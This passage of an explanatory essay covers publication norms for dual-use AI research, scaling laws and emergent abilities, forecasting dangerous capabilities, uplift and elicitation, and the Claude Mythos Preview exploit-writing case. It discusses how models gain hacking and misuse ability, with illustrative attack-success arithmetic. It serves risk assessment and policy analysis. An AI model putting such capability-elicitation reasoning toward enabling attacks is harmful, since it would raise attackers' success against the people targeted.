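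Under the framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could understand and apply it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" between experts and amateurs, where they can use the result but could not have discovered it. The effect also depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled teams that had not quite reached it. Working code helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help anyone who cannot afford the training run.

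How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and what it costs to put in place. Publication helps with software flaws because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every customer over the internet. Master-key systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the key that opens every door in a building from a key that opens one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing designs for enriching uranium helps defenders even less, since knowing how a centrifuge works does not help anyone build a better shelter.

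Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their disclosure practices from computer security without checking whether the same conditions applied. AI often imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit social customs that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, which worked because people reasonably treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases.

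Shevlane and Dafoe's framework has held up better than that conclusion. Forged text and voices were major worries in 2020, but the clearest dangerous capability of 2026 is finding software flaws, where by their reasoning disclosure often favours defenders. A reviewer therefore needs to know which misuse to expect before they can get an answer from the framework. For a new optimiser, nobody can say who the attackers are or whether a patch exists.

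Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a paper by the family of methods likely to grow out of it, because a narrow reading of a single paper can mislead. When OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, some critics said it was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later models soon began to fix that. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask researchers to consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. Both pieces of advice are sensible for a paper on faking faces, but for a general method the first requires reviewers to foresee everything its successors will do, so it is open to the argument from generality.

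### Restricting applications and leaving foundations alone

Hagendorff argues for withholding some results. He accepts that the harm from a new technology rarely comes from one paper, but says researchers regularly publish findings that others will almost certainly abuse. His examples include software that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs and tools for making fake videos.

Researchers can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Hagendorff lists eight levels of availability, from the bare idea through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a finished product. The researchers who built Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, released pseudocode but not source code, to protect online poker. Hagendorff responds to the claim that someone else will do the research anyway by arguing that restraint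 can spread among scientists just as carelessness does, and that others are not certain to make a given discovery.

But he does not extend this to general methods. Because machine learning is usually general-purpose, he calls efforts to restrict foundational research "misleading" and would limit only very specific applied work. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it means accepting most of what the doubters claim, since the results that reviewers are most likely to recognise come after the general methods behind them are already public.

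In 2009, Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope identified several problems with legal bans on any kind of research, which *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) summarises. A ban in one country moves the research to another, and legislators struggle to define what they are banning. Nobody can reliably predict which advances will be harmful. Laws also go out of date, and interest groups can use them for their own ends.

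The history of biology supports several of these points. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, legislators in five American states proposed bills against human cloning. The wording would not have covered the technique used to make Dolly, but it appeared to cover natural identical twins. A 1958 American law banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996.

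Marchant and Pope would reserve legal bans for the most extreme risks and otherwise rely on professional norms, codes of conduct and restrictions on publication, a position fairly close to Hagendorff's. Restrictions on publication avoid some of the problems of definition, because editors can judge a finished paper instead of a category. They are still hard to enforce. Hagendorff cites interviews in which mathematicians, asked what they would do with a fast method for factoring large numbers, typically said they would post it online at once.

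### Three attempts in practice

The best-known trial began in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, comments and product reviews. It released a version with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) immediately, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, partner universities studied how readily readers believed the generated text and how people might misuse it.

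OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse". Hagendorff doubts that OpenAI's monitoring could have found much more, because it mainly covered online communities and would have missed covert campaigns and future misuse. Alternatively, the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. We cannot tell from the trial whether OpenAI's caution was necessary, because there was no comparison in which it released everything in February.

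OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2, and while it was still withholding the full model, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show how easily a malicious group could do the same. A team at the University of Washington went further and released Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because it believed defenders needed to study one. The specific danger OpenAI had foreseen was forged text, and screening GPT-2 for disinformation would not have alerted anyone to the hacking skills of its distant successors.

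In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of broader impact that discussed possible harms as well as benefits. Researchers doing theoretical work could say that they foresaw no consequences for society, and reviewers could not reject a paper over the statement alone. The organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements, and the concerns it found included familiar worries about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. The statements are weak evidence of how much researchers could have foreseen, though, because they had little to gain from describing a serious danger in their own work.

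An anonymous survey removes some of that pressure. Between April and June 2022, Kaffee and colleagues asked researchers in language technology about the misuse of their work. Of the 256 people who began the survey, 48 completed it, nearly all of them in Europe or North America. About 77 per cent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. Almost a third took no steps to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, taken by 23 per cent, was to choose tasks that seemed unlikely to be used for harm, though respondents did not explain how they judged this.

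Respondents also rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Applications of language technology averaged 4.3, while machine-learning methods averaged 3.2. Some of these averages come from very few answers, and people who chose to finish a survey about misuse probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Still, the ratings are consistent with researchers seeing danger more easily in an application than in a general method. Kaffee and colleagues list harms for each area, including manipulation, oppression, surveillance and crime. They don't name hacking or biological weapons, although "crime" or "military application" may cover some answers about them.

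As of 2026, a few companies make much of the decision about what to publish, and outsiders find it hard to judge their reasons. Hagendorff noted in 2019 that withholding a result can double as marketing. The companies also withhold whole models, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both firms doubt whether some of these should ever be released.

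OpenAI and Anthropic recently held back findings about weaknesses in cryptography. According to VandeHei, they talked privately with the American government for months before their announcement in December. This case was easy to recognise because the findings pointed directly to a familiar harm and new standards already offered a defence. But researchers at the two companies had found their weaknesses separately, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that secrecy is less useful in that situation. Anyone else with a comparable model might also find them, so secrecy could give defenders time to change their systems but could not keep the knowledge from attackers indefinitely.

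## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

A reviewer can often predict fairly exactly how a better optimiser will affect a model's loss, even without being able to say what harm it will lead to. Developers do a series of small, cheap training runs, fit a curve to the results, and use it to estimate the loss a much larger run should reach. Anyone who hopes to predict dangerous applications would like to predict dangerous skills in the same way, but whether they can depends on how closely a model's skills follow its loss.

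### From computing power to loss

In its simplest form, a scaling law relates the loss L to the computing power C that developers spend on training:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain however much computing power researchers used, because text is not fully predictable. Even a perfect model could not predict with certainty the name a novelist will give a new character. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. Researchers find E, A and the exponent α by fitting the formula to completed training runs.

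If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible loss by about 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Another factor of ten cuts what is left by another 11 per cent. To halve the reducible loss, developers would need 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. That would be expensive, but a company can calculate the cost beforehand.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found an exponent of about 0.05 for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which popularised a formula with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text:

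L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of training text. Every piece of text passes through the whole network, so the computing power C grows in proportion to N × D. When developers divide their computing budget optimally between model size and text, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a + b)). If a and b are both 0.1, then ab/(a + b) is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05.

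The two groups disagreed about how best to divide computing power between model size and training text. The 2020 results implied that developers with ten times the computing power should make the model more than five times larger and give it less than twice as much text. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but less than a quarter of the text. The 2020 curve had fitted its data extremely well, but developers who followed it under-trained their models, using too little text for their size, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

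Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method, including how carefully each group had tuned its small models. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the algorithm changes the weights at each step. To measure the effect of tuning, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but its forecasts were weak. They needed 256 combinations to get accurate forecasts.

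This is fairly good news for foresight because the smallest of these models train in under an hour on a single chip. A university group that does the tuning could learn something about how a new method will affect the loss of larger models. But Lourie and colleagues also found that small errors compound when researchers extend the curve, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than 600 times the size of their largest model.

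### A smooth average can hide a sudden skill

A good forecast of the loss would be enough if skills followed it closely. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that they do not. Their thesis was that a large model's overall loss is highly predictable but its specific capabilities are not. The team worked at Anthropic and included Kaplan, so some of the people who had shown how much was predictable were now warning about the rest. They listed four distinguishing features of large generative models:

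1. General performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions.
2. Specific capabilities can appear abruptly.
3. Inputs are open-ended. Users can ask about anything, so nobody may know about a skill until someone happens to ask for it.
4. Outputs are open-ended. Even for a fixed question, it is hard to know beforehand what the model will write and whether it will be harmful.

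Three-digit addition is a clear example of an abrupt gain. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Gopher showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing earns 25 per cent. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full model scored 60. At Google, a hundredfold increase in the size of a model that writes programs brought very little improvement. When researchers then enlarged it from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that worked rose from 6 to 13 per cent.

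The loss can fall smoothly throughout because any one skill accounts for only a tiny part of it. Suppose one piece of text in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits on each one, while a model that can add has almost none. Learning to add therefore lowers the average loss by about 3.3 millionths of a bit. A forecaster could predict the loss correctly to four decimal places and still not know whether the model can add. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where the average temperature for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day.

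Reliable scaling laws make a larger model a safer investment, so companies build it and then have to decide whether to release it without knowing much of what it can do. Experiments on smaller models may not help, because those models may lack a harmful skill that the larger one has.

Open-ended inputs make a model's behavior hard to predict even after the model exists. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, but players who chose the right words could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models of different sizes could predict if a criminal defendant will reoffend, an application they thought nobody should use. They gave the models descriptions of defendants from a Florida county, and they present the case as an example of how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed as models grow. Developers had no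 reason to include such a task in their ordinary tests.

These examples establish that abrupt gains happen. They cannot tell us how common such gains are, because the team picked them for being abrupt.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues collected many more cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Their examples included arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. In each case, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

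If these jumps in ability are real, forecasters have little evidence to go on, because earlier models' scores of zero look the same whether the next model will have the skill or no model ever will.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models, known as emergence, come from how researchers score the tests. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the apparent cases occurred under just two measures. One gives credit only if the whole answer is correct, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers with a measure that gives partial credit, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence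 in networks that process images by choosing a strict enough measure.

Suppose a task has 30 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. If one mistake ruins the attempt, the model succeeds with probability q³⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Researchers who record only completed tasks will see almost no improvement until accuracy reaches 90 per cent, and then a steep climb. If they also record the steps within each task, they will see gradual improvement throughout.

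Three-digit addition fits this explanation reasonably well. If we treat the three digits of each answer as equally hard and independent, getting 1, 8 and 80 per cent of sums right means getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. Accuracy per digit rose no faster with each doubling of model size between 13 and 175 billion parameters than between 6 and 13 billion.

Small tests make a jump in scores look even sharper. A model that completes each step of a 30-step task with 80 per cent accuracy has almost a nine in ten chance of failing all of 100 attempts, so its testers will probably record a score of zero even though the model can already do the task on rare occasions.

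The reply doesn't explain every case. Lourie and colleagues, reviewing later work, conclude that carefully chosen measures make task scores less irregular but don't remove the irregularity entirely. Some scores fall as models grow, and others fall and then recover, so a forecaster who replaced every strict measure with a more lenient one would still be surprised by some results.

### When only the completed task does harm

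Danger can arrive abruptly even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the underlying skill grows smoothly. An exploit with one wrong memory address will usually crash the target program without letting the attacker in. Exact-match scoring seems harsh in an arithmetic test, but it is close to the right measure of danger for exploits.

If a model's success rate on each step of a 30-step task rises from 84 to 98 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from about half a per cent to about 54 per cent. A similar effect may explain the jump in working Firefox exploits from one Anthropic model to the next. An outsider who saw only the completed exploits would have had very little warning of the jump.

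The reply is more helpful to forecasters because it gives them something to measure before models can complete the whole task. If successive models have succeeded at each step 80, 85 and 90 per cent of the time, evaluators can reasonably prepare for 95 per cent and calculate that one attempt in five at the whole task will then succeed. To do this, they need to know the steps and have a test for each.

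Predicting success on a long task from average accuracy per step also assumes that the steps are roughly independent and equally hard, which real steps often are not. A model that always gets the first 29 of 30 steps right and always fails the last has an average accuracy of 97 per cent but never completes the task. When someone finds a way past that one obstacle, success may jump from zero to nearly 100 per cent, and no one could have predicted the jump from the average. Errors can also matter less than the calculation implies, because an agent may notice a mistake and fix it.

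Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 30 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or 71 per cent. For a crime that is easy to repeat and hard to detect, a model therefore becomes dangerous long before it is reliable. If the first failure would alert the victim, 4 per cent may be tolerable for a while. A forecaster needs a threat model to decide which benchmark score is dangerous.

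### How well forecasters can predict a specific task

Researchers usually forecast a model's score on a task in two stages. They first use a scaling law to predict the loss from computing power, then use an S-shaped (logistic) curve to predict the score from the loss. Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and others found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably, so forecasters could not count on extending the curve for most tasks. Lourie's later paper with Cho cites this result as a reason for caution.

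Part of the problem is that the average loss discards information about which pieces of text a model predicts well. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to use some of this information. The network forecasts a language model's later scores from the model's scores so far and the probabilities it assigned to 256,000 separate pieces of text. They trained the network on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks.

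They then gave the network the scores from the first 20 per cent of new training runs and had it predict the other 80 per cent. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the team gave the logistic method the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also good, with its 80 per cent ranges containing the true score 77.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. The average error was half a point on a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, but 5.3 points on a set of yes-or-no questions, where predicting the average score from the training data would have been off by 7 points.

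An error of two points is small enough to be useful, and the network predicted well even on tasks it was not trained on. But in every test it used the language model's early scores on the same task. The largest language model had 12 billion parameters. Many of the tasks were multiple choice, so even a poor model could get some answers right by guessing.

Many dangerous tasks are beyond every current model, so there are no early scores to extrapolate from. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) address this by having a model read a solution instead of writing one. A solution contains many small decisions, and a model that cannot yet solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when it reads them. They computed 80 measures of how closely a model's predictions matched an expert solution at each point,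 then combined them into one score.

They tried this on 18 models and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They fitted the combined score on four benchmarks, used the fit to rank the models on the other two, and repeated this for every possible pair. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave only 0.36. In a separate experiment, they followed models during training and forecast their accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of other methods.

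The "experts" in the ranking experiment were three stronger AI models. Ranking existing models is also easier than predicting when a future one will reach a given level. The idea still seems promising for known dangers. A security team could write out a complete attack on a test network and track how well each new model predicts the steps, possibly well before any model could carry out the attack alone. If developers increase training compute fivefold each year, an 18-fold range covers a little under two years.

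Post-training complicates these predictions. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to account for it by estimating how high models can score after post-training, given the amount of pretraining. Using scores from about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves, they drew a curve that 98 per cent of models should fall below. For a pretraining run of 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on difficult mathematics problems.

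To test whether the curves hold over time, the team fitted them to models from one period and applied them to models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. In mathematics, the limit kept rising.

The curves are more useful for budgeting than for safety. By design, 2 per cent of models exceed them. These are the models a safety forecaster most needs to know about, but the method does not indicate how far the best will exceed the curves. Zhang and colleagues compared successive periods only over the range of computing power common to both, so none of the four successes was a forecast about larger models. They add that a new kind of training recipe or architecture could raise the limit for the same computing power.

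Loss has a similar weakness as a guide to finished models. Lourie and colleagues report that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if nobody can predict which ones. With post-training, the relationship between loss and capabilities changes over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all of them reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. At constant pretraining loss, their scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the rate at constant loss was 52 per cent as high, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, someone who predicted the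 loss perfectly would still have missed about half of the progress.

### Dangers that nobody has thought to measure

Each kind of forecast needs some measurement to start from.

| Forecast | What the forecaster needs first |
|---|---|
| Loss of a larger model | Losses of smaller models trained in the same way |
| Score on a task, from the loss | Scores on that task from models that do better than chance |
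| Later scores in a training run (Hu and colleagues) | Early scores on the task from the same run |
| Ranking of models on a hard task (Patel and colleagues) | Written solutions to the task |
| Highest score after post-training (Zhang and colleagues) | Scores of many models with similar computing power |

Loss is the only thing researchers can forecast without first defining a task. Ganguli and colleagues make this part of their thesis, noting that the tasks researchers usually measure are not the only ones that matter.

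Once people have identified a danger, they can therefore try to forecast it by building a test, breaking the test into steps, writing out solutions and following the trend in scores. Cyberattacks are a good candidate because researchers described them years before models could carry them out. Nobody can build a test for a danger they haven't thought of, so there are no scores to extrapolate, and better statistics would not help.

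One way around this is to measure skills that many different dangers would require. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that can work alone on a week-long project is more worrying than one that loses track after ten minutes, even if nobody can list everything it might be used for. This measure would give some warning of unnamed dangers that depend on long, unsupervised work, but not of those that need only a single clever answer.

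General measures of AI capability can also improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four, including METR's time horizon, and found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three. The fourth, which gives a model five attempts to solve unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models easily with reinforcement learning. A forecast that is correct for those fields could be badly wrong for persuasion or laboratory work.

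### The acceleration of 2026

The loss had been the steadiest trend available, but its rate of decline also changed in 2026. In November, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain date the change to February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times faster.

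The units make this sound smaller than it was. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the figures on OpenAI's chart use natural logarithms. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 therefore means that it typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40 per cent. At a loss of 0.70, that probability would be 50 per cent.

A change in the pace of progress does not by itself contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, not time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without such a chart, outsiders cannot tell whether the new models departed from the old curve or just moved along it faster.

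If we use the exponent of 0.05 and ignore the irreducible part of the loss, lowering the loss from GPT-4's level by 0.022, a year's fall at the old pace, takes about 1.6 times as much computing power. Lowering it by 0.156, a year's fall at the new pace, takes more than 40 times as much. Better algorithms or data can substitute for some of that computing power. The exponent comes from different text and much older models, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that the years before 2026 were unusually slow and that 2026 was unusually fast.

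This fits an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research and computing power in a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is true. If it is right, much of the acceleration was a delayed gain that OpenAI cannot repeat.

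According to Lorica, however, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. In that case, the faster pace might continue or increase. The 13 published points fit both accounts, which lead to very different forecasts for the next two years.

Some of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per piece rises even when the model is no worse. This would have hidden some progress during the slow years and made the later fall look more sudden. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. The researcher Toby Ord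 suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and has pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results somewhat weaken the objection about code training, since the losses of downloadable models on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together.

Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. But the two sets of figures are hard to compare because companies use different data and divide text differently.

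Measures of capability also changed pace, but not at the same time as the loss. Epoch AI links the acceleration in its three measures to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several kinds of curve fitted the data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In 2025 an analyst who relied on the loss would have thought that progress had nearly stopped, just as models were improving faster than before at mathematics and programming.

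Even with the right curve, a forecaster would still have needed to know which skills appear at which point on it. When OpenAI released its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted this. OpenAI's forecast that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 will be hard to score, because almost any impressive new skill would count as a success.

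## How a capability becomes a dangerous application

A forecaster who knew exactly which skills would appear at a loss of 0.7 would still know only what models can do in tests. Whether those skills cause harm also depends on how hard people try to draw them out, what tools those people connect to the model, how skilled and well funded they are, what they could have done without AI, and how well their targets defend themselves.

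The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on written biology questions. Experts average 38 per cent, and the best models now score far higher. But AISI notes that knowledge alone does not make a model as helpful in the laboratory as a trained researcher, so it also tests whether models can write a procedure and work out why an experiment has failed.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the study of misuse into three stages. Testers first ask whether a system can do the harmful thing even once (plausibility), then how well and how cheaply it does so compared with other methods (performance), and finally whether anyone is doing it in the real world (observed use). A company can test plausibility quickly and before release, but the result reveals little about harm. Observed use reveals much more, but it comes too late to prevent the first cases, and criminals hide what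 they do. Somebody also has to think of the misuse before any of this can begin. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts and studying past incidents, but they accept that "risk assessment is constrained by threat ideation".

### Uplift

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act, compared with the other means available:

U = P(success with AI and other means) − P(success with other means alone)

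The other means include search engines, textbooks, hired experts and older AI models. The figures below are invented and cover three kinds of attacker who try to break into small companies' networks.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Extra break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 4.9 points | 49 |
| Competent criminal | 100 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 20 |
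| Expert | 10 | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 0.5 |

Break-ins rise from 17 a year to about 87. Competent criminals gain the most per attempt, as we would expect from Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", but novices cause most of the increase because there are so many of them. The 20 extra break-ins by competent criminals may still matter more than the 49 by novices if novices mostly deface websites while competent criminals lock hospital records.

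The table holds the defences and the number of attempts fixed, but both are likely to change. If defenders use the same model to fix flaws and stop four in five of the attacks that would have succeeded, the total falls back to 17. If AI makes it so easy to attempt an attack that 5,000 novices try instead of 1,000, novices alone succeed 250 times, although the uplift per attempt has not changed.

A model's measured uplift also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises a novice's chance by half a percentage point over the previous one. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds little to what people already have, but together the ten models raise the chance by five points, which is more than the total uplift for novices in the table.

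Researchers can measure uplift with a trial in which some people have AI and the internet and others have only the internet. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation ran such a trial on planning biological attacks in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). They found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model. The trial used models from 2023, and small trials can easily miss a real effect. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, a trial with 20 people in each group would miss the increase more often than not.

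### Capabilities that grow after the test

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because its testers have not drawn the skill out. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools or further training. Goldstein and Sastry cite an experiment in which a model did better when the words "Take a deep breath" came before the task. If such a small change can help, testers can hardly know when they have tried enough. Training the model to do the dangerous task gives stronger evidence, because a model that still fails is unlikely to succeed without that training. Even then, a better method found later may draw the skill out.

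In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it write several answers and pick the best. For each, they estimated how much more computing power the developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most of the methods were equivalent to increasing that computing power more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run, which meant that many people besides the developer could afford it.

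For this reason, Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, under which evaluators treat a model as having a dangerous capability if later improvements could plausibly give it one. Suppose a dangerous skill appears in models trained with 10²⁶ operations, and later improvements are worth a fivefold increase in computing power. Evaluators should then start to worry about models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The margin's reliability depends on how well evaluators can forecast those improvements.

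Users can also get more from a model by letting it work for longer. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models on two simulated attacks, reports that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power spent at the time of use:

steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Every tenfold increase in spending therefore adds the same number of steps, b. If b is 4 and a model completes 10 steps for $10, it will complete 14 for $100 and 18 for $1,000. The researchers saw no plateau, so a tester who stops at $100 has not measured what a rich gang or a government could get from the same model. Prices also differ between models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model.

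Developers may also improve a model after outsiders have tested it. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed a simulated attack on industrial controls. A later version of the same model completed them in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

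### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview, the model that found and exploited flaws in every major browser, is the best-documented case of a dangerous capability appearing in a general-purpose model. Its developers saw early signs in training that it would be very capable in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says they were worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind, before making an early version widely available to employees on 24 February. Later testing showed how good it was at hacking, a skill that Carlini and colleagues attribute to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, not to explicit training. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners, for defensive work.

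Anthropic's existing tests were little help in measuring the skill. In each of ten trials, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that the company took from Cybench, a public collection of hacking puzzles. A perfect score shows only that a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough for the model when Anthropic announced it.

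The company's researchers had therefore turned to real software. In one search, which cost less than $20,000, the model found dozens of problems in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, including one that was 27 years old. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports on various programs and gave exactly the same danger rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. But maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws by the day of the announcement, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret and outsiders could not check them.

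Harder public tests followed within weeks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview produced full exploits for 21 of them. No other model produced any in the same set-up. Another model produced two, but only with proprietary software built around it, which shows how much a result can depend on elicitation.

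A second benchmark, ExploitGym, gives models two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws, with some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, on 15. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws could be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview exploited a little over a quarter of those.

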